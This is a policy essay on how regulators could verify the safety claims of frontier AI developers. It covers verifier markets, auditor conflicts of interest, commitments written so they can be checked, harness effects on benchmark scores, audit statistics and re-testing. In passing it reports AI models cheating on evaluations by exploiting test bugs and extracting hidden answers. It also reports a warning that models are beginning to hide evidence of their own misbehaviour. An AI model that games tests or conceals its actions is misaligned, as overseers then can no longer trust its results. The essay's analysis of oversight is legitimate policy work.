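Most current proposals for outside testing of frontier models would create a market of independent verification organisations (IVOs). Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version in 2023, and Hadfield calls the approach "regulatory markets". The government sets the level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Developers must pay one of these regulators to oversee them, and a regulator that fails to achieve the required level can lose its licence.

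Dean Ball, a policy writer, has proposed a similar scheme that he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, turned it into model legislation. Fathom's version is voluntary, and developers that join gain some protection from lawsuits. Scholl points out that Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator impose real penalties on a developer, while Fathom's verifiers could do little except withdraw certification, which would lose them a paying client.

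Like Brundage and colleagues, supporters of both schemes expect private testers to keep up with AI better than governments can. They add that competition would push verifiers to improve their tests. The German evidence makes the comparison with bank supervision less reassuring.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require the largest AI developers to retain a licensed IVO. It covers developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would assess each developer's safety policies and how it monitors and reduces risk. The assessment would also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

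An IVO would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the lab and the regulator, an under secretary in the Commerce Department, at the same time, so the lab could not soften the report before the regulator saw it. The IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and it would have to say in the report if the lab had limited its access. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model.

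The bill leaves much of the technical method to the IVOs. An applicant for a licence would submit its own plan of benchmarks and other tests, and the under secretary would have to judge whether it was adequate. How much testing an IVO did itself, and how much it relied on the lab's results, would depend on the plan.

The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if technology made its methods obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix but the lab had failed to act, which gives it a strong reason to report problems in writing.

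However, the bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A careless IVO could lose its licence, but it would not have to compensate anyone. The largest labs would have to retain an IVO only after the regulator had licensed one with room for a client. If no suitable organisation applied, they would have no IVO, though the bill separately requires them to hire an outside firm each year to check that they follow their own policies.

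Connecticut has gone further than Congress by enacting a law. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations in a multi-year pilot. A company with a certificate would have an advantage in court but not full immunity from liability. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

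AI Frontiers also says, incorrectly, that California's bill on IVOs, SB 813, failed in 2026. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill became law on 9 September as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, and CIO Dive, a technology news site, reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

The confusion may have arisen because the bill changed so much. An early version let California's attorney general approve private certifiers. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would presume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. By July, the bill instead set up a state commission to write standards for auditors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final summary mentions neither the commission nor the legal presumption. It gives a state agency until January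 2028 to act on selecting and regulating IVOs, and describes no duty for developers to hire one.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. According to a CalMatters summary of the bill, it sets several conflict-of-interest rules, including a ban on auditors negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the register. But the rules do not seem to remove the basic conflict, which is that the company can still choose its auditor.

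### When developers pick and pay the verifier

Critics of IVOs focus on this conflict. If labs can choose among several verifiers, they have reason to prefer the quickest and cheapest one the government will accept. Scholl adds that customers may not object. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code because they would suffer in a fire. Some buyers of an AI model might prefer light testing and more features, since many of the people the model could harm are not customers.

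Supporters can reply that a verifier with a bad record would lose its licence. Scholl doubts that governments would carry out this threat. Clients abandoned the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after its client Enron collapsed, but he says governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its accountants paid a fine of just $745,000. Organisations that can test AI are also scarce. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Fewer still can probably test for biological weapons or advanced hacking. If a regulator had licensed five verifiers and revoked one licence, the labs using that verifier might not find a suitable replacement.

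One remedy is for the state to assign verifiers, as Gujarat did. Scholl accepts that random assignment would stop labs from shopping around but says it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. A verifier assigned clients by lottery would have little reason to invest in better methods. This is a serious objection to a pure lottery, but the regulator could keep verifiers competing by giving more assignments to those whose findings held up when someone else repeated the tests, or by paying them more, as the researchers did in Gujarat's second year.

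Assignment would also work less well in a small market than it did among Gujarat's hundreds of plants. With half a dozen labs and perhaps five verifiers, each lab would soon have dealt with every verifier, and a verifier would know it might later want a contract or a job from the lab. Assignment would still stop a lab from dismissing a strict verifier, which may be its main benefit.

AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance. An insurer would have a financial reason to test carefully and to charge a dangerous lab more, because it would have to pay the claims if it underestimated the lab's risk. Rating agencies, by contrast, lost little when the bonds they had praised collapsed. Having to pay for its mistakes gives an insurer an advantage over an IVO that is immune from lawsuits.

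Insurance has its own weaknesses, though. Insurers normally set prices from past losses, and there are few from frontier AI. A catastrophe could also cost far more than an insurer has, bankrupting it and leaving the public to bear the rest. The insurer would go bankrupt whether the loss was ten or a thousand times its capital, so it has little reason to distinguish between them. Insurance therefore seems better suited to ordinary hacking and fraud than to the worst cases, for which governments most want testing. An insurer would also need experts to examine the models, and would have to recruit them from the same small field.

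The federal bill offers a partial remedy without changing who pays. The under secretary could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. The bill seems to allow a different IVO to do this, which would resemble a back-check. But in Gujarat, auditors knew in advance that independent staff would re-measure a fixed share of their visits. Under the bill, an official would have to decide to order each repeat, and may do so rarely, especially if the lab or the first IVO objects. A better version would require a set number of repeats each year, on tests chosen at random.

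### Evaluators who work inside the labs

Meanwhile, labs have begun to arrange outside evaluations themselves. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced what NPR calls the field's first embedded evaluation partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. The evaluators get access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement. Companies that signed the voluntary White House accord later that month also promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

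Embedding addresses a weakness of ordinary outside tests, in which testers see too little and arrive too late. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release, but it received only four and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. An evaluator already working inside the developer would not have to start from nothing each time.

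But embedded evaluators may also be less independent. Accenture already works with a different part of Anthropic to persuade businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, so it may lose other income if the relationship worsens. The two companies did not mention this potential conflict in their press releases. Accenture referred NPR to those releases, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions. This conflict does not show that Accenture's evaluators will be lenient, but lawmakers restricted such side business for financial auditors and rating agencies, and no law does so for embedded evaluators of AI.

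Refusing a lab's money removes only some of a tester's conflicts of interest. The non-profit METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, apart from free use of the companies' products. Yet it disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also shares a research centre with some lab employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the labs. METR deserves credit for publishing this, and says it now has a conflict-of-interest policy.

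An evaluator's freedom to publish matters at least as much as its access, because the regulator learns nothing if an evaluator finds a serious problem and cannot tell anyone outside the lab. Anthropic seems to accept this in principle. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a framework that the company proposed in June 2026 for a future law. Evaluators would receive the lab's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report, then publish a review saying whether they agreed with the lab's main claims. They could not reveal trade secrets or security information, but would otherwise be mostly free to criticise the lab, including how it had treated them.

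These terms would be a good model for any embedded team, but they still let the lab choose the evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a non-profit, told NPR that companies have "all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate for outside evaluation would change this. A law could let the evaluator send its findings directly to the regulator, as the federal bill does for IVOs, and stop the lab from ending the contract early without the regulator's consent.

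The evaluators could also agree among themselves to refuse bad terms. AEF-1 is a modest step towards this, because organisations that adopt it answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Those answers made public that SecureBio had four days for its evaluation, but the standard did not get SecureBio more time, and OpenAI released the model anyway. A stronger industry body could require its members to refuse evaluations shorter than a set minimum. Labs could then hire a non-member, unless the law recognised only the body's members.

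### What a public tester would change

A public tester does not depend on labs for business, so no lab can dismiss it for a harsh report. But it may have other reasons to be lenient, for example if the government wants its country's labs to stay ahead.

Hiring public testers may not achieve much by itself, however. In a separate part of the Gujarat experiment, the researchers hired recently retired pollution board staff to inspect a random selection of plants more often, which roughly doubled inspections from two to four a year. According to the preliminary analysis by Duflo and colleagues, these plants received more citations and closure threats but did not significantly reduce their pollution. The researchers think this was because an inspection was still several steps away from any penalty. A public AI tester that could only publish advice might have the same problem.

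The back-checks made less use of independent staff and seem to have been more effective. In the reformed system, private auditors still did the routine work and the technical team repeated only a fifth of their visits, but the auditors could not know which ones. For AI, this suggests that a public team should repeat some of the private testers' work, as well as take part in the most dangerous tests.

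The regulator could not copy the proportion directly, because there are so few frontier models. If the labs released ten in a year, re-testing a random fifth would leave eight unchecked, possibly including the most dangerous. It would do better to repeat a few tests on every major model, without telling the lab or its auditor beforehand which tests it will repeat.

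## Writing commitments that can be checked later

Repeating a developer's tests can expose a broken promise only if the promise specified what the developer would test and what result would count as failing. Companies' public promises about AI safety have often left out these details. The clearest evidence comes from eight promises that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

### How sixteen companies scored on their 2023 promises

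Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard their model weights and share information about risks. The White House set up no way to monitor whether they did. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

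The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tested its models internally. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, citing a document and a quotation each time. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

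OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%. On testing for dangerous abilities and other risks, the average was 35%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered every risk named in the promise.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The study's abstract gives an average of 17% and says that eleven companies scored zero, but its results section gives 22.9%. The gap is due to Palantir, a data company, which has three points in the study's detailed table but appears in the text among the companies that scored zero.

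A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight promises obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A point rests on the company's own account, so it doesn't prove that the company did the work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies control their scores by choosing what to publish. A regulator should therefore treat a zero as a reason to ask for records. If the company had also promised to keep those records and hand them over, failing to produce them would be a breach, whether or not it had done the work.

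Some promises were too vague to score reliably. One was to work on "protecting children", and Meta earned the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. The software company Salesforce said its rewards for people who report security flaws met another promise, but it got no point because it did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems. Other promises did not apply to some of the companies that made them. The promise to label AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that produce either and got the points automatically.

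### Eight things to fix in advance

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. For safety testing, a regulator needs to specify eight details. The table applies them to a typical pledge, "We will test for dangerous capabilities before release", with hacking as the example capability. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | What the pledge leaves open | A clause the regulator could check |
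|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model, and with which tools | "This covers the model with the attached digital fingerprint, together with its instructions, tools and safeguards. If we change any of these, we will test again." |
| Trigger | Whether "release" includes use inside the company | "We will test before anyone outside the testing team uses the model, including our own staff." |
| Test and harness | Which test, and how hard the testers try | "We will run 400 hacking tasks, drawn at random by the regulator from its secret pool, once each. We will use a version without safeguards and the tools and budget in the annex." |
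| Threshold | What counts as dangerous, and what happens then | "Unless we show that the model can solve less than 5% of the pool, only the testing team will use it until the regulator accepts our safeguards." |
| Allowed error | How sure the result must be | "We will count the model as below 5% only if it solves no more than 11 of the 400 tasks." |
| Evidence kept | Whether anyone can repeat the test later | "For five years we will keep the model, the harness and full logs of every run, including abandoned runs, and open them to the regulator." |
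| Deadline | How long the regulator has to respond | "The regulator will have our results 20 working days before anyone outside the testing team uses the model." |
| Amendment | Whether the company can change its mind | "We will change these terms only with the regulator's written consent, and never for a model we have begun to test." |

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. Without one, a lab could test one version and release another. The fingerprint clause as written would require a new test after every small update, so a regulator might agree on a list of minor changes that need only a shorter check.

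Much depends on which models a promise covers and what triggers it. The first version of the 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release a slightly weaker one without any obligation to the White House. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a promise to test "before release" might not yet have applied to it.

The threshold clause puts the burden of proof on the developer when it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold. A pledge that applies only when a model has definitely crossed it may never take effect. Anthropic, for example, has found that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are not enough to show that the risk is high.

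A lab could keep all eight clauses and still test for the wrong thing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that safety tests rest on assumptions that developers seldom defend. These are that the testers have thought of every important way the model could cause harm, that any model capable of the real attack could also do the practice tasks, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. A model that can carry out an attack by a route the testers never imagined may fail every practice task and still be dangerous.

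Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to stop development if the justification is inadequate. They also believe that nobody can yet justify many of the assumptions, especially for models that act on their own. Enforcing their rule strictly could therefore halt frontier development, which few governments would accept. A regulator could still require developers to list their assumptions, so that its staff would know which ones to challenge when they repeated a test.

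### The same model with two harnesses

A commitment has to specify the harness, because the same model can score very differently with different harnesses. The non-profit ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a player must work out without instructions. It published two results on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

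The two runs used different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

If OpenAI had promised to stop work on any model that scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-3, nobody could have told whether Astra triggered it. The benchmark does not measure danger, but a hacking test could have the same problem.

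The difference also misled people who compared models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage widely compared it with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison too. OpenAI already knew how much the harness mattered, having described the effect on Sol in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

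ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. For a safety threshold, the higher score matters more, because an attacker would use the best tools available. However, a lab has a commercial reason to find the best harness for a benchmark it advertises, but not for a test on which a high score would delay a release.

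The best harness will also change after the lab signs the commitment. A regulator could require one run with a fixed harness, so that it can compare results over time, and another with the strongest harness the lab uses or sells. The higher score would determine whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### How much error to allow

The limit of 11 tasks in the table comes from *Conformance as a Distribution*, an October 2026 proposal for how to audit companies that deploy AI systems. It treats compliance as a claim about the failure rate across a stated mix of uses. The claim is made at a stated level of confidence and expires on agreed terms. The paper argues that the EU's conformity assessment for high-risk AI gives neither a confidence level nor an expiry.

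Before the audit, the parties specify the exact system, the mix of uses, the highest acceptable failure rate and the tolerated chance of passing a system that should fail. They also specify how long the result stays valid and what will replace the system, such as human staff, if it has to be withdrawn.

Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 5%, the tolerated chance of a wrong pass is 2.5%, and the auditor draws 400 tasks at random. A system that fails exactly 5% of the time would average 20 failures, but luck would sometimes produce fewer. The company therefore passes with *k* failures only if a system at the limit would do that well no more than 2.5% of the time:

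P(X ≤ k) ≤ 0.025, where X is the number of failures in 400 independent trials with a 5% chance of failure each.

The largest *k* that satisfies this is 11. The hacking clause uses the same arithmetic but counts tasks the model solves instead of tasks it fails.

Under this rule, a regulator that saves money by running small audits will fail more companies whose systems are within the limit. By the paper's calculations, a system with a true failure rate of 3.3%, well inside the limit, would pass an audit of 400 tasks only 33% of the time, but would pass an audit of 1,600 tasks 91% of the time.

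Companies that fail will want to try again, and each attempt gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. An *error budget* limits the total chance of a wrong pass over all the attempts. For example, a regulator with a 5% budget could allow a 2.5% chance on the first attempt and halve it for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

The paper simulated 24 successive audits under three ways of setting the budget. The unacceptable systems failed at exactly the 5% limit. Halving produced at least one wrong pass in 1% of the simulated histories, but it passed only 21% of the acceptable systems. Giving every attempt a fresh 5% passed 94% of the acceptable systems and produced at least one wrong pass in 23% of histories. Under the third method, alpha-investing, a company earns more budget when it passes and loses some when it fails. This method passed 92% of the acceptable systems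 and produced at least one wrong pass in 34% of histories.

The paper favours alpha-investing over a fresh 5% because it guarantees a limit on the share of passes that are wrong. But in this simulation, the fresh 5% did slightly better even on the paper's measure of that share, 1.6% compared with 2.7%. Halving seems the best choice for dangerous-capability tests, where a wrong pass could do great harm and a lab should not need 24 attempts.

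An average can also hide a rare but serious problem. If a system fails 15% of the time in 1% of its uses and 2% of the time elsewhere, it would pass the 400-task audit 85% of the time. An auditor sampling from ordinary use would need about 31,200 tasks to guarantee the system's performance in that 1%. Requests for help with weapons are probably a tiny share of what people ask a model, so a regulator should test them separately.

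The proposal leaves several problems unsolved. It counts all failures as equally harmful, so an error in an invoice matters as much as instructions for an attack. Somebody must decide whether each result was a failure, and a company that controlled this decision could corrupt the audit. A system may also change how people use it, making the agreed mix of uses out of date soon after the audit. The results come entirely from mathematics and simulations, not from tests of real AI systems.

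### When the company can rewrite its own promise

Even a precise commitment is of little use to a regulator if the developer can change it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is a good case to study because the company publishes its changes to the policy. *Silent Revision*, by contrast, describes undisclosed revisions.

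In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, according to the company's public log, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The lapse was easy to identify because the policy set a specific deadline. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed and poorer tests. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Both changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic was relaxing rules that it was itself supposed to follow.

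Version 3.0, released in February 2026, made a much larger change. Under the first version, from 2023, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge. It kept the existing safeguards but turned some stronger future ones, such as security against theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry.

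Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the new version. First, its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, as with the biology tests. It had tried to resolve the ambiguity with a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

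*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes two further arguments for the change. Anthropic feared that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they prefer an honest policy to a pledge the company would not have kept. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments"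 but giving it credit for saying so openly.

People also disagree about how firm the old pledge was. Since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but he conceded that people could easily have thought it was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy wrote that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times.

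For a regulator, the written terms matter more than what employees said about them. The policy let Anthropic change its promise to pause without anyone else's agreement, so a regulator could not safely rely on it. That remains true now that Anthropic has chosen to pause. In November 2026 it stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company called the delay a precaution. No pledge in its policy required the pause, so the policy would not stop Anthropic from ending it early.

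Freezing every commitment would be a mistake, though, because some thresholds will turn out to be badly defined. Anthropic issued three more versions of its policy in the three months after version 3.0, and one of them clarified an ambiguous threshold. The regulator could allow corrections like this after a short notice period, but require its consent for any change that weakens a test, threshold or safeguard. In either case, the old terms should still apply to any model the lab has already begun to test.

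### Promising a process or an outcome

Version 3.0 also changed the kind of promise Anthropic makes. In the old policy, Anthropic promised an outcome, to keep the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level. In much of the new one, it promises to follow a process. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from its models and explains its decisions to proceed. Outsiders can check whether a report came out on time much more easily than whether a risk is acceptable. But Anthropic could publish every report on time and still release a dangerous model.

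In a 2003 article, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer examined what they called management-based regulation, in which a regulator requires companies to study their own risks and plan how to control them. A food processor, for example, works out where contamination could enter and how to prevent it. A regulator could instead prescribe particular equipment or methods, or set a result and let companies decide how to achieve it. Drawing on food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, Coglianese and Lazer concluded that management-based regulation can work well when results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one method to suit them all.

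Frontier AI meets the first condition, since nobody can wait for catastrophes to measure how well a lab prevents them. It meets the second less clearly, because the few labs build similar products, though their methods change quickly. Coglianese and Lazer also warned that what counts as good management is often unclear. A regulator with few technical staff could confirm that a lab had written a plan but be unable to tell whether it was any good.

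A process commitment can at least be specific. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing the two sets of findings. The goal had a deadline and a test, which most pledges lack. But it was not binding, and Anthropic carried out the comparison itself. A regulator could have made the goal checkable by requiring Anthropic to keep both sets of findings for an outside expert to compare.

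A regulator should ask developers to commit to an outcome where it can measure one easily. For example, a lab could promise that its model will refuse at least 90% of a secret set of dangerous biology prompts, and the regulator could test this in a few days. For risks that nobody can measure well, such as a model sabotaging its developer's research, the regulator has to accept a commitment to follow a process instead. It should then specify which records the process must produce, because without them it can't check whether the developer followed the process.

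## Checking the developer's results

Once a developer has made a precise commitment and kept the records, a regulator can check its results in five main ways. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Access it needs | A false claim it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | The full text, and answers to questions | "Our tests rule out this danger", when the tests covered only part of it |
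| Inspecting raw logs | Records of every run, including abandoned ones | "The model solved 9 of 400 tasks", when it solved 30 |
| Repeating a random sample | The same model version, tasks and harness | "Anyone who runs this test will get our score", when nobody else can |
| Running tests the developer has not seen | The model, and computers the developer cannot watch | "The model refuses dangerous requests", when it has only learned to refuse the ones in known tests |
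| Observing on site | Staff, internal systems, and models in use inside the company | "Nobody used the model before we tested it", when engineers had used it for weeks |

The stronger checks do not replace the weaker ones. An inspector could spend a month in a lab's offices without learning whether a model can help make a weapon, because that requires testing the model.

### Reading the report and the logs

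Reading a safety report takes little effort, and an expert may notice a conclusion that the evidence does not support or a danger that nobody tested for. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, using more than the public text. For the 2025 review, METR also had internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a later report.

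Most of that evidence still came from Anthropic. Readers can ask for more detail about a suspicious number, but they cannot detect a false one that is consistent with the rest of the report. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. They publish scores on tests of a model's behaviour, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training only taught the model to do well on those tests.

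A log records what the model did during a test and how its tools responded. With complete logs, a regulator can recalculate the score and find successes that should not count. METR (2026) found several when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

There may be far more logs than people can read. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A regulator will probably have to use AI to search logs too. Its staff should then read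 a random selection of the logs to find out how much the AI misses.

Logs are also only as reliable as the system that keeps them. A lab could run a test ten times and hand over only the log from the run it liked best. To prevent this, the regulator could require the lab to register each run before it starts, so that a missing log would be obvious. Even an honest lab could hand over a misleading log if the model had covered up evidence of its own misbehaviour. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems are starting to do this, and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

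### Repeating a random sample

The regulator can also repeat some of the developer's tests. Suppose a share *p* of the results is materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to affect a decision. When a re-test lands on a wrong result, it catches the error with probability *s*. One random re-test therefore finds an error with probability *ps* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *ps*. The chance that *n* re-tests all find nothing is (1 − *ps*)^*n*, so:

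P(at least one error found) = 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*

If 5% of the results are wrong and a re-test never misses an error (*p* = 0.05, *s* = 1), five re-tests have a 23% chance of finding an error. Reaching a 95% chance takes 59 re-tests, or 119 if a re-test detects a wrong result only half the time (*s* = 0.5). If 20% of the results are wrong, reaching a 95% chance takes only 14 perfect re-tests.

The formula slightly overstates the number of re-tests needed when the developer has reported only a few results, because the regulator would not test the same result twice. If five of 100 results were wrong, 45 perfect re-tests would give a 95% chance of catching at least one of them.

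A sample with no errors can still miss a wrong result. After 59 re-tests without an error, the regulator can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the results are wrong, but one of the wrong results could be the one that allowed the release. If a lab falsified a single result out of 100, five random re-tests would have a 5% chance of finding it. Random re-testing is better at exposing general carelessness than one well-chosen lie. The regulator should therefore use the random sample for routine results, in addition to checking the tests that could stop a release.

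The arithmetic assumes that the regulator chooses at random from all the results. If it followed a fixed schedule, like the alternate weeks in which US regulators and Boeing have certified new aircraft, the company would know when to be careful. The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent, so that missing one does not make the regulator more likely to miss the next.

Re-tests are often not independent when the regulator borrows the developer's equipment. Suppose there is an even chance that the shared test harness has a fault that hides every error, and that otherwise re-tests catch every error. On average, a re-test of a wrong result still catches the error half the time. But 119 re-tests would find an error only about 50% of the time, instead of the 95% expected if they were independent, because a faulty harness would make them all miss. Using a second harness built by someone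 else would improve those odds, but running more re-tests on the same one would not.

The developer can also undermine random choice by controlling which tests the regulator can repeat. If five of a lab's 100 results are wrong, and the lab says that ten tests, including those five, are too sensitive for outsiders to run, the regulator could repeat the other 90 and find no errors. The lab may be acting in good faith, since the most dangerous tests are often the most sensitive. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's agreement with the evaluator Apollo Research includes such an exception, which lets the company withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". A regulator that accepts an exception should count those results as unchecked and not assume that they resemble the rest.

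Slow access has a similar effect. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, outside testers often share a single connection to a model, with a usage cap, and some now get days to work instead of weeks. If a regulator planned 59 re-tests but had time for only five, its chance of finding an error would fall from 95% to 23%.

### When a second test does not settle the question

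Two honest teams can run the same tests on the same model and still disagree about what the results mean. METR alone reached three very different answers from its own data when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR was measuring Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness.

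| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure may make the estimate too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The right choice may depend on the purpose of the estimate. Someone hiring a programmer wants the work done properly, while an attacker does not care whether a model breaks the rules. In a test of hacking ability, finding a hidden flaw in the test environment is arguably evidence of the skill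 being tested.

Repeating the tests would not settle which method is right, because someone would still have to decide how to score the new cheating attempts. The uncertainty is also so wide that a second team using METR's usual method could get 30 hours without contradicting the 11.3-hour figure. The commitment therefore has to specify how to score cheating, as well as which harness to use.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed none of its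 conclusions. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

The outcome of a case like this would depend on who had the burden of proof. Suppose a lab had promised to hold back any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Sol would pass under METR's usual method but fail under the other two. If the lab had to prove that its model was below the threshold, it would have to hold the model back until there was a better test.

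### Tests the developer has not seen

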